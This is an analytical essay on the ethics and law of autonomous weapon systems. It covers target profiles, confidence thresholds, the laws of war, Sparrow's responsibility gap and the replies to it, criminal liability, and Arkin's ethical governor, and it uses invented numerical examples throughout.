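# Power in autonomous weapon systems: the ethical conditions for delegating targeting, and who controls the result

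## What an autonomous weapon is and who decides when it attacks

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person activates it, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, applies the term to weapons as old and crude as landmines. It also applies it to the rapid-firing guns that protect warships from missiles, and to some "loitering munitions", small aircraft that circle with a warhead until a target appears.

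According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armies have so far used most of these weapons, except mines, only against missiles, radars and warships. They have done so mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene. The same paper reports growing military interest in swarms, in artificial intelligence (AI) for targeting, and in offensive weapons with a wider range of targets. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and, according to the Turkish news site Anews, still disagree on whether new rules should be legally binding.

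People still make decisions about what such a weapon attacks. They make them early and in pieces, and the people concerned may never meet.

### One attack, from the profile to the strike

In a hypothetical case, an army wants to destroy the enemy's air-defence radars, which sit on lorries and move every few hours. It buys loitering munitions with cameras.

Months or years before the attack, designers produce the target profile, the stored description that the weapon matches against sensor data. Moyes (2019), in *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*, defines a profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force, and argues that any weapon that finds and strikes its own targets must have one. A mine's profile may be no more than a weight on a pressure plate. Article 36, the British organisation that published Moyes's work, describes producing a profile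 as encoding a human concept, such as a tank or a person, in a pattern of data. The pattern is always cruder than the concept. A profile for air-defence radar, for example, might describe a lorry of a certain length with a flat panel on the roof, which could also match a broadcasting van.

Engineers train an image classifier for these munitions on thousands of labelled photographs, so nobody writes the target profile down in words. The labellers decide what counts as a radar lorry, and the training process picks out whatever features separate those pictures from the rest. Moyes (2019) suggests prohibiting weapons with machine-learned profiles if commanders do not know which characteristics the weapon responds to. States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, must also review whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. The ICRC reads the treaty as requiring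 another review if machine learning later changes how the weapon selects targets.

A classifier of this kind returns a score, and somebody has to choose the confidence threshold, which is the score at which the weapon attacks. A stricter threshold leads to fewer strikes on the wrong vehicles but misses more real targets. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 radar lorries and 990 civilian lorries pass beneath the munitions. At a loose threshold, the classifier accepts 9 of the radar lorries and 2 per cent of the civilian lorries, or about 20, so 20 of 29 strikes hit the wrong vehicle. At a strict threshold, it accepts 6 radar lorries and 0.2 per cent of the civilian lorries, or about 2, so 2 of 8 strikes hit the wrong vehicle and four radars survive. When real targets are rare, even a small error rate can mean that a large share of strikes hit the wrong vehicle.

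The laws of war do not specify who chooses the threshold. A programmer can fix it in the code, a procurement official can write it into the system's requirements, or the manufacturer can leave it as a setting for the commander. If it is fixed in the code, the commander may never learn that it could have been set differently.

On the day of the operation, the commander chooses the area and the duration, then activates the weapon. These choices matter as much as the engineering. In a stretch of desert with 10 civilian lorries instead of 990, the loose threshold would produce about one mistaken strike in every five operations, compared with 20 in a single operation on the busy road. The ICRC holds that commanders must judge, when they activate the weapon, whether every strike it could make would be lawful, across the whole area and period, allowing for all changes they could reasonably foresee.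 It adds that nobody can do this without strict limits on the weapon and on where it operates.

Forty minutes later a lorry comes into view, its score passes the threshold, and a munition dives. No person chose that lorry or the time of the strike. As Neil Davison, a policy adviser at the ICRC, says, "It is the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike, not the user."

The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) describes weapons as making "kill–no-kill decisions". The ICRC rejects this language, arguing that a human always makes the decision to launch. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood likewise argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that machines execute processes and do not make choices. The dispute is partly about words, but it bears on when the attack begins, which lawyers disagree about. The ICRC holds that each strike is an attack that begins when the weapon is activated,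 because that is the last moment at which a human is certain to be able to assess it. If the attack began only when the sensor data matched the target profile, the legal duties would apply when there might be nobody present to carry them out.

### Drones with pilots, software that advises, and the verb "identify"

Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote pilot picks the target and fires. A missile that steers itself toward a tank that a gunner has chosen also falls outside the ICRC's definition. Lundgren and Wood explain why the difference matters by dividing an attack into six tasks that militaries distinguish: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Software that finds targets raises far more worries than software that tracks what a person has already found.

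Decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for a person to approve, are closer to the border of the definition. The ICRC treats them as a separate subject because they do not themselves attack. The distinction is sound as a definition, but it leaves largely open how much the approving person really decides. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* calls on states to stop using AI-driven target recommendations until rules exist for them.

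A weapon that a human supervises can still be autonomous. Engineers and lawyers often speak of a human "in the loop" (the weapon cannot fire without one), "on the loop" (a human can intervene) or "out of the loop". *Warfare* describes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its sector. Its commander can switch it off, but it selects and engages targets by itself, and it may do so faster than anyone could react. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and it expressly includes supervised weapons. Whether the supervisor has meaningful human control, enough for the weapon's effects to reflect human judgment and for someone to answer for them, is a separate question.

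The American and Red Cross definitions are similar and very broad. In 2017, Britain's Ministry of Defence used a narrow one. It reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and stated in the same document that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry defined the term so strictly in order to make that statement. Britain has since replaced the definition.

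A single word can change which weapons a definition covers. In September 2025, the Group of Governmental Experts, the body of CCW states that works on autonomous weapons, met to discuss a draft covering weapons that "select and engage" a target without human intervention. A few delegations wanted to restore "identify" before "select", but *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that delegates meant different things by the word. For some, a weapon identifies a target when it recognises something in the field that fits its profile, as the munitions in the example do. Others took identifying to mean developing the profile in the first place. On that reading, the definition would exclude the munitions, because their designers developed the profile, along with many weapons already in use. The ICRC raised this objection.

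The Group's draft of December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025), included "identify" but added that a weapon still meets the definition when a human operator sets the parameters of the target. The characterisation that the Group agreed in 2026 also has all three verbs. Several delegations had pointed out that meeting the definition does not make a weapon prohibited. However, any rules that states attach to the term would not apply to weapons outside the definition.

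### What the laws of war require

Three rules govern every attack, whatever the weapon.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. Some objects, such as tanks, warships and military radars, are military by nature and remain so. Others become lawful targets only through how someone uses them. The ICRC describes a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front, which is a military objective only during that use. It is hard to see how a profile that describes the vehicle could also describe its use. The law also requires attackers to direct a weapon at a "specific military objective". SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, records that some lawyers accept a whole class of objects as specific enough, while others contest this. The army in the example never aims at a particular radar, so its attack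 depends on the more permissive reading.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The test depends on what the attacker could foresee, whatever happens afterwards. A radar lorry in an empty field at noon may be a proportionate target, and the same lorry beside a market an hour later may not be, even though the camera returns the same score both times. The commander must therefore have excluded the market in advance. States also differ over how to count the advantage. Destroying a single radar may bring little, while the collapse of an air-defence network brings a great deal. The ICRC accepts that a commander may weigh each strike as part of a concerted operation, provided that the operation has defined limits. Strikes that are not part of such an operation must each be justified separately.

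The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, to keep civilian harm low, to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and to warn civilians where circumstances permit. A feature that switches the weapon off after a set time helps, but in the ICRC's view it does not satisfy the rule by itself. If attackers could feasibly reduce civilian harm by using a different weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, the rule may require them to do so.

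Each rule calls for a judgment about circumstances. With a rifle or a piloted drone, someone can make that judgment seconds before firing. A commander using an autonomous weapon has to make it when activating the weapon, about situations that have not yet arisen, and has to rely on what the designers have built and what they have disclosed.

### Three forms of power

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three ways of having power over others, all of which occur in targeting.

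The most visible form of power is getting one's way when people disagree about a decision. For example, a staff officer wants to keep the munitions away from the main road, but the commander overrules the officer and the munitions fly over the road.

People can also hold power by setting the options that others choose from. Suppose a manufacturer delivers the munition with one target profile, a fixed match threshold and no way for an operator to approve a strike before it dives. The commander can still choose the place and the hours, but cannot require a stricter match or approve each strike. The manufacturer has limited the commander's choices without overruling any decision. These limits may also have come from the ministry that wrote the specification, if it asked for this design.

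Lukes added a third form of power, the power to shape what people want or take to be normal, so that no disagreement arises. For example, officers who have trained for years with ship guns that fire at missiles without approval may see the same mode as a routine software update when it is introduced for use against lorries. This form is the hardest to prove because, as critics of Lukes have argued, people who accept an arrangement may simply agree with it. To support the claim, one would want evidence that officers who knew of the alternatives chose differently, or that somebody kept those alternatives from them.

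An army can therefore leave the decision to attack with its commanders, as the law demands, while much of the power over the attack moves elsewhere. Whether that is objectionable depends on what delegation ought to preserve, and here the proposals differ. For the ICRC, in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, human control has to keep a sufficiently close connection between what the user intends and what the weapon eventually does. Campaigners put more weight on the victim, and Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023) calls the need to prohibit weapons that target people a central issue. A weapon could pass one test and fail another: an accurate drone that hunted soldiers might break no rule of war and still treat them as data. Five conditions cover most of what participants in the debate have proposed:

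- Someone can fairly answer for a wrongful death.
- The weapon obeys the laws of war at least as well as people do.
- Humans keep real control over what it attacks.
- The attacker treats the people under attack with respect.
- The use of force stays under political control.

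## Sparrow's surrendering soldiers: who is responsible when the machine kills wrongly

The philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) gives the best-known defence of the first condition, that someone can fairly answer for a wrongful death. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that nothing malfunctioned and that the orders were clear. The machine had reasons of a kind. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it wanted to avenge other robots. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow concludes that there is nobody to charge for the aircraft's attack.

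Philosophers call a wrongful harm for which no person can fairly answer a responsibility gap. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, credit the term to Andreas Matthias, who used it in 2004 for machines that adapt to their surroundings and so become partly unpredictable. Sparrow's argument that autonomous weapons open such a gap can be set out in six steps:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
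2. The programmers cannot justly answer for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.
3. The commander who sends the weapon cannot justly answer for it either.
4. The machine cannot answer for anything.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. Using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and leaves their relatives with no answer about who killed them and why. He adds the practical point that courts cannot deter war crimes if they have nobody to prosecute. He accepts that accidents happen in any war, but he objects to weapons that typically cause deaths for which nobody is responsible. He thinks this objection also applies to anti-personnel mines.

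Programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the buyer takes on the responsibility. A machine that learns from experience may also do things that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies would rather hold the commander responsible, as they do with artillery, where whoever gives the order to fire accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then influence what it does without determining it. The commander would take the blame for something he or she did not control.

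Sparrow argues that a machine can be responsible only if it can be punished, and that punishment requires the kind of suffering that would move us to sympathy. Docking a robot's wages or destroying it would not be punishment if the robot did not suffer. If it were capable of that kind of suffering, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses this premise at length, but the premise matters little for any weapon an army could buy today.

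Sparrow's conclusion is also narrower than his title suggests. He says existing autonomous weapons are like other long-range weapons that may go astray, and the problem grows as weapons become more autonomous. The radar-hunting munitions described earlier fall outside his argument because they match pictures to a profile and have no reasons of their own. Language-model agents may come closer to falling within it because they interpret an order before carrying it out. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) later set out an ethical case for allowing autonomous targeting in specific settings.

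### Child soldiers and the adults who arm them

Sparrow uses child soldiers to show that something can make decisions without being responsible for them. A child with a rifle decides whom to shoot, but does not understand the moral dimensions of killing well enough for punishment to be appropriate. The adults who sent the child do not control that decision. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons would be in a similar position, because they would act too independently for anyone else to be responsible for their decisions but would be too limited to bear that responsibility themselves.

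In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard (2017) denies that a weapon could make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. He calls that idea incoherent in the paper behind the essay, *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017). If the weapon is a genuine agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, and it may also have rights, so switching it off could be a serious wrong. If it is not an agent, its supposed decisions are those of the people who programmed and deployed it. They are responsible for what they knew or should have known, to the extent that they could have acted differently. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. Robillard thinks it makes no moral difference whether a set of decision procedures is carried out by software or by office workers.

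That seems too quick, because a nine-year-old with a rifle makes a genuine decision to fire, and few people would hold the child fully responsible for it. Robillard's reply is stronger when it turns back to the people behind the weapon, and this part does not depend on the claim of incoherence.

Simpson and Müller accept the middle ground but deny that it excuses the adults. In the case of the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted and armed children in central Africa, they hold its leader, Joseph Kony, and the lieutenants who helped him responsible for the killings the children committed. This does not depend on how evil the group's aims were, because even when a task is permissible, it is negligent to give the tools for it to someone who lacks the competence to use them, as when a parent hands a learner driver the car keys and stays at home. Simpson and Müller do think a gap can occur in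 other cases, such as the 1993 murder of the toddler James Bulger in Britain by two ten-year-old boys, whom nobody had armed and sent out to kill. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for it.

An army does arm its weapons and send them out, so this reply seriously weakens the second and third premises. It also undermines the fifth, because Simpson and Müller extend responsibility to politicians and regulators, whom Sparrow's list leaves out. However, the reply depends on negligence. If an army tested a weapon carefully and found that it made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, it would be much less obvious that anyone was negligent in using it, but the weapon would still kill some people wrongly.

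### What a commander controls

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, concentrates on the commander. He changes Sparrow's case to make it much closer to how real weapons fail. The drone is ordered to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets, and it mistakenly classifies the surrendering soldiers as legitimate.

Himmelreich accepts Sparrow's premise that responsibility requires control, and he defines control demandingly. A commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would occur if the commander gave a particular order and would not occur otherwise. By this definition, the commander does not control the strike on these particular soldiers, because in a similar situation the same order might have led the drone to bomb someone else, or nobody. But the commander does control whether the drone goes out, and therefore whether anyone risks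 being bombed by it.

To show that this is enough, Himmelreich describes a killer with two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer has no control over which captive dies, but we would not excuse him on that account. Since the killer has evil intentions and the commander may not, Himmelreich adds a second case. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous, and both the climber and a ranger die. The head of the team may have done nothing blameworthy but is still what Himmelreich calls answerable, and must explain the decision and perhaps apologise for the harm.

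Distinguishing answerability from blame removes much of the unfairness that worried Sparrow. It would be unjust to imprison a commander for a strike they could not control, but not to demand that they explain why they took the risk. Relatives might still find the explanation unsatisfying, because the commander can tell them why the drone was sent but not why it killed their son in particular. But an artillery officer whose shell landed on a house could not tell them much more, and Sparrow accepts that the officer is responsible.

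I think Himmelreich's argument is weaker on what the commander has to know. He argues that anyone can foresee mistakes, and that armies will test their weapons and tell commanders how often they malfunction. But a commander can foresee that something may go wrong without knowing how often it will, or for whom. If the supplier fixed the match threshold in the code and never disclosed the error rate on busy roads, the commander chose to take a risk without knowing its size, and the supplier owes part of the explanation. Himmelreich also limits his claim to commanders who have a real choice about whether to deploy the weapon.

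### Twenty wrongful attacks in a thousand

Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks, and 30 of them wrongly kill people whom the law protects if soldiers choose the targets, but only 20 do if autonomous weapons choose them. These numbers are invented, and whether software could make fewer such mistakes in practice is a separate dispute. Is anyone responsible for those 20 attacks?

Simpson and Müller approach the question as engineers would. No bridge can withstand every flood, so society decides how reliable a bridge must be, a standard they call the tolerance level. If the bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. If it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, which the standard did not require it to survive, nobody may be to blame. For some products, we cannot tell from a single failure whether the standard has been met. If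 one patient hallucinates after taking an anti-malarial drug, we can learn little from it until we know how many others did.

Applied to weapons, the standard requires that the risk of unjust death for non-combatants be lower than it would be with an all-human force, and as low as is technologically feasible. One objection is that the army has made its own soldiers safer by exposing foreign civilians to a new danger. Simpson and Müller reply by comparing the weapon to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, but the villagers are better off as long as they are less likely to drown than before. They hold that nobody is blameworthy for the 20 wrongful attacks if the weapon meets both requirements. Somebody may still be responsible in a weaker sense and owe compensation, as a drug company may for the side effects of a drug it was right to sell.

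So somebody should answer for the 20, though possibly without being blamed. But 20 being fewer than 30 is not enough to show that the weapon met the standard.

However, the army might carry out more attacks. If the weapons are cheap and it launches 2,000 attacks instead of 1,000, the same error rate produces 40 wrongful attacks. People on the ground are then in more danger, even though each attack is safer. Above 1,500 attacks, there are more wrongful attacks in total than before.

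Machines may also wrongly attack different people than soldiers do. Suppose 5 of the soldiers' 30 wrongful attacks hit people who were trying to surrender, while 15 of the machines' 20 did. Using the machines would reduce the total but make surrendering three times as dangerous. Simpson and Müller discuss a similar case from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death. One policy halves the risk for everyone, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves 11 but exposes a million people to five times their original risk. They agree that the second policy is objectionable because it sacrifices some people for the benefit of others. By the same reasoning, a weapon should have to reduce the risk for those who surrender as well as for non-combatants overall.

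Blame also depends on what was feasible. Suppose that a stricter match threshold would have prevented 8 of the 20 attacks while causing the army to miss very few real targets. Whoever chose the looser threshold is to blame for those 8. (The requirement cannot be to minimize errors regardless of how many real targets are missed, since that would mean never firing.) If the weapon recorded its match scores, investigators could identify the 8, because their scores would lie between the two thresholds. This supports the claim in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) that AI does not erase accountability. The paper argues that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, while a machine can leave a detailed record with which to hold a commander to account. In this example, the record would implicate whoever set the threshold, who may not be the commander.

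As with the munitions over the desert and the busy road, the figure of 20 applies only to the conditions in which the army measured it. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* makes the same point about rifles, which may jam more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest.

Sparrow could reply that these numbers are irrelevant, because we may not kill people in a way that leaves nobody responsible, even to reduce the number of deaths. But if the first premise is absolute, it requires us to accept ten additional wrongful attacks so that someone can be held responsible, which is a lot to ask of the additional victims. The premise is more plausible as a warning that the number of wrongful attacks will rise above 20 once nobody fears the consequences, and we could in principle check whether it does.

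We also shouldn't assume that anyone answers for the soldiers' 30. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45 per cent of US soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has likewise answered the accountability argument by comparing machine mistakes with human ones. A reply to him, *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), rejects that framing and focuses on how hard it is to attribute war crimes to people who had little or no control over the targeting. Even though courts may excuse an honest human mistake, autonomous weapons may still increase the share of deaths for which courts can convict nobody.

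### Can criminal law reach the designers?

War crimes generally require a guilty mind. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) warns that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. In her view, nobody can or should be held criminally liable in such a case. Convicting a blameless officer to close the responsibility gap would be the injustice that Sparrow feared.

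The doctrine of command responsibility offers less help than one might expect. Under it, courts can convict commanders who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent their subordinates' war crimes. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons obscure this responsibility because they divide the decision among the machine, its developers and its operators. A more basic obstacle is that the doctrine applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine has no guilty mind, which such a crime requires. The person who activated the weapon is a better candidate for blame, as *Warfare* suggests, but only if that person knew enough about what it would do.

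The lawyers Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, quoted by the blog Rethinking SLIC, observe that a highly autonomous weapon could partly or fully replace combat personnel in their traditional roles. If the weapon's designers make some of the decisions soldiers used to make, it seems natural for them to take on some of the liability too.

Charging an engineer with a war crime is difficult because the crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and the engineer may have labelled the training photographs years before the war began, in a country that never joined it. Prosecutors could avoid this problem by treating the engineer as an accomplice, since the crime itself takes place during the war. But an accomplice must assist a crime, and here nobody had the guilty mind that a crime requires. The statute of the International Criminal Court also requires that someone who aids a crime does so for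 the purpose of facilitating it. An engineer who wanted the munition to hit radar lorries, but built it badly, did not have that purpose.

Recklessness looks more promising. ITSS Verona, a security-studies group, suggests that the court could accept *dolus eventualis*, which roughly means foreseeing a risk of the crime and going ahead regardless. Lawyers dispute whether the court's statute allows this. If it does, what a person foresaw would matter, and the people furthest from the battlefield can be the most certain that the weapon will kill wrongly. With the invented numbers, a commander who orders a single attack foresees a 2 per cent chance that it will be wrongful. The official who approves the weapon for 1,000 attacks should expect about 20 wrongful ones and, if the errors are independent, has only about a 1 in 600 million chance of seeing none.

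That certainty alone would not be enough to convict them. Recklessness usually means taking an unjustified risk, and the official can point to the soldiers' 30 wrongful attacks. The case would be much stronger against a supplier who falsified the tests, or an official who knew about the stricter threshold and rejected it to save a little money, and criminal law could plausibly reach people like these. It is unlikely to reach a designer who made an honest choice that turned out badly, and I don't think it should.

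Even a guilty person may be hard to convict. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* argues that intent or negligence is very hard to prove when algorithms are inscrutable and adapt unpredictably. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), published jointly with a Harvard Law School clinic, finds significant hurdles in civil as well as criminal law. A reader who commented on Robillard's essay pointed out that even if somebody is always responsible in principle, we may be unable to work out who. Detailed records would help if the army and the supplier had to hand them over.

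Crootof looks to tort law, which can compensate people for harm without finding anyone guilty of a crime. Simpson and Müller want governments to set the tolerance level in advance, and to license weapons only after thorough testing. Their slogan is "Regulate; don't ban." Regulators would then scrutinise the designers' choices before anyone dies. But the government licensing a weapon would usually be the one that wants to use it, and many of the people at risk would live in other countries and have no vote in its elections. Simpson and Müller see a role for international organisations in holding badly governed states to account. A well-governed state might also be tempted to set the tolerance level too low when the victims are foreigners.

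## Arkin's ethical governor: whether software can follow the laws of war

The invented comparison of 20 wrongful attacks by machines with 30 by soldiers is based on the assumption that a weapon could obey the laws of war better than people do. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since 2007 that this is possible, and he tried to design such a weapon. According to Communications of the ACM, the US Army gave him $300,000 over three years to survey opinion, design a system and test a prototype, though it was unclear whether the Pentagon would use the result.

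The central part of the design is the "ethical governor", which Arkin named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the software that controls the weapon and the hardware that fires it. It receives a proposed attack and permits, changes or blocks it, but does not look for targets itself.

### How the governor decides

1. The control software proposes an attack, and the sensors report what the target appears to be, with a degree of certainty. Below a threshold that people set before the mission, the governor withholds fire.
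2. The governor turns the sensor data, the map and the orders into statements that are true or false, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone".
3. It checks these statements against prohibitions, which people have encoded from the laws of war and from the mission's rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). If any prohibition applies, it withholds fire.
4. It checks them against obligations, which come from the rules of engagement. If no order requires this attack, it withholds fire.
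5. It takes the weapon most likely to destroy the target, tries each point from which the aircraft could release it, discards any that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected harm.
6. If that harm is acceptable for a target of this importance, it permits the attack. Otherwise it tries a less effective weapon, and if none is left it withholds fire.

The fourth step is stricter than the law, which forbids some attacks and permits the rest without requiring them. Under Arkin's design, the weapon may not attack a target that the orders do not mention.

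Arkin's team ran the prototype in a simulation. In one run, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries counted as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a way to drop a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill anyone in the taxi. In both runs, the team assumed that the drone had recognised the soldiers and the vehicles correctly.

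### One strike, with invented numbers

Suppose a drone finds three army lorries near a hospital. Its classifier identifies them with 93 per cent confidence, and the threshold is 90. The lorries are inside the permitted zone, and the orders require attacks on convoys. Staff officers have rated convoys 3 out of 5 for importance, and the designers have allowed up to two expected civilian deaths for targets at that level. The numbers here and in the table are invented.

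| Weapon and release point | Chance of destroying the convoy | Expected civilian deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb, from the north | 90% | Not calculated | Rejected, because it would damage the hospital |
| Bomb, from the east | 90% | 4 | Rejected, because the southern release does less harm |
| Bomb, from the south | 90% | 1.5 | Permitted |
| Missile, from the south | 60% | 0.2 | Never examined |

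The governor has the drone drop the bomb from the south. It doesn't evaluate the missile, because the bomb is already within the limit of two deaths. If the limit were one death, the bomb would fail the test and the drone would fire the missile. So the algorithm selects the least harmful release point for a given weapon, but doesn't compare weapons to find the least harmful one.

Compared with the missile, the bomb adds 30 percentage points to the chance of success and 1.3 expected civilian deaths, or about 4.3 civilian deaths for each additional convoy destroyed. That is more than twice what the designers were prepared to accept for a whole strike. A commander might still defend using the bomb, but nobody decided to use it here, because the result followed from the order in which the program tries the weapons. The rule on precautions, however, requires attackers to choose their weapons with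 a view to minimising civilian harm.

At a threshold of 95 per cent there would have been no attack. The designers had to settle other values too. Arkin's prototype used a small table, which his team called purely hypothetical, to set how much collateral damage was acceptable for each level of target importance. It allowed none for the least important targets, "low" damage at level 2, "medium" at levels 3 and 4, and "high" at level 5. Somebody would have to decide how many deaths count as high and whether level 5 has any ceiling. They would also have to decide how much a ruined school counts against a life, because the harm score combined casualties with damage to buildings.

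Making people write these judgments down has some merit, because lawyers could read the governor's table before a strike and object to it, whereas a pilot's sense of what is excessive may go unexamined until afterward. But the lawyers would need access to the table, and they would have to notice details such as the order of the search.

### The responsibility advisor and the override

Arkin wanted people to accept responsibility before the weapon was launched. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a "responsibility advisor", a program that first checks the operator's authority and date of training. The operator picks a mission that a superior has approved, then reads and accepts each obligation to fire, which is shown with real cases from the news. The program then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the training. Finally,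 the operator types his or her name.

This is their reply to Sparrow. The responsibility gap closes, they argue, if people accept responsibility openly and in advance. They also assign responsibility to whoever writes the rules of engagement and whoever translates them into code, which includes some of the designers. However, a typed name shows only that the operator accepted the mission, not that blaming the operator would be fair, because no one can learn from a list of rules how often the camera will misidentify a bus as a troop carrier. The team's feasibility test did not address this. An experimenter played a naive user and confirmed that the right obligations and prohibitions appeared. The team left it to later experiments to test whether the advice made users more law-abiding.

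The operator can also overrule the governor. One person can stop an attack at once, but forcing an attack that the governor has blocked takes two people, ideally the operator and a superior, who must first read each rule they are about to break. The system then reports them to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to leave this option out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing." This claim is too hopeful, because a governor that receives a wrong classification will still permit a wrongful attack.

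The override logic also has a flaw. The design combines the governor's decision with the operator's override by an "exclusive or", which reverses the decision whenever the override is on. Suppose the operator uses the override to block a permitted strike, and a moment later the lorry stops beside a hospital, so the governor forbids the strike too. If the design is taken literally, the override would now reverse that refusal and enable the weapon. A separate stop command would easily fix this once someone noticed the problem.

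### Fear, anger and the survey from Iraq

*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, gives six reasons for thinking that machines could behave better than soldiers. The first is that a robot can risk being destroyed while it waits to find out whether an approaching figure is armed, whereas a soldier may shoot because waiting could be fatal. Machines could also carry better sensors, combine information faster, and report crimes by the soldiers they work beside. They need not feel anger or fear. They could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already expect. Arkin mentions the belief that this contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the American warship *Vincennes* in 1988.

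Arkin expects machines to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. To show how soldiers behave, he relies on a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq. The survey sampled 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to Harben's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007). About 10 per cent reported hitting or kicking a noncombatant, or damaging Iraqi property, when it was not necessary. Those with high levels of anger or heavy combat exposure were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. Arkin adds that 17 per cent thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.

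These answers are alarming, but they are weak evidence about targeting. An autonomous drone would not kick a civilian or smash a door, nor would it prevent a soldier from doing so. The survey did not measure how often soldiers shoot the wrong person, which is the error rate an autonomous weapon would have to improve on.

Soldiers' conduct can also improve. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) studied an American brigade in Iraq whose leaders discussed clips from war films with their troops for 60 to 90 minutes. Before the training, 13.6 per cent of the soldiers surveyed reported needless damage to private property, compared with 5.0 per cent three months afterwards. The share who would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent. The study compared anonymous answers from two samples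 of roughly 400 soldiers at different points in the deployment, so calmer conditions or more guarded answers could explain part of the change. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* calls the study a notable exception in an under-researched field. If the training helps even half as much as it seems to, it would be odd to compare new weapons with soldiers who never received it.

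A drone pilot on another continent doesn't need to shoot first in self-defence either, so Arkin's first reason favours all uncrewed weapons, including remotely operated ones. He replies that people have abused remotely operated drones too, and that killing from far away can numb those who do it. But the governor could also restrain these pilots. In Arkin and colleagues' design, when a person is in direct control, the system can warn of any rule the shot would break and require a second pull of the trigger. It therefore seems right to compare a weapon that has a governor with a human who has one too. The human might notice something that no rule covers, and the software might stop the human from firing in anger.

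### Can the weapon tell who is a civilian?

Noel Sharkey, a British professor of AI and robotics, thinks the governor skips the hard part. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, calls it a "back-end system" that depends entirely on information from other systems, which nobody had yet built. Arkin largely concedes this. His own list of "daunting problems" includes software that is better at telling combatants from noncombatants. (Sharkey also claims that the governor has no means of drawing inferences, which is unfair to the prototype. It used a small logic program to apply its rules.)

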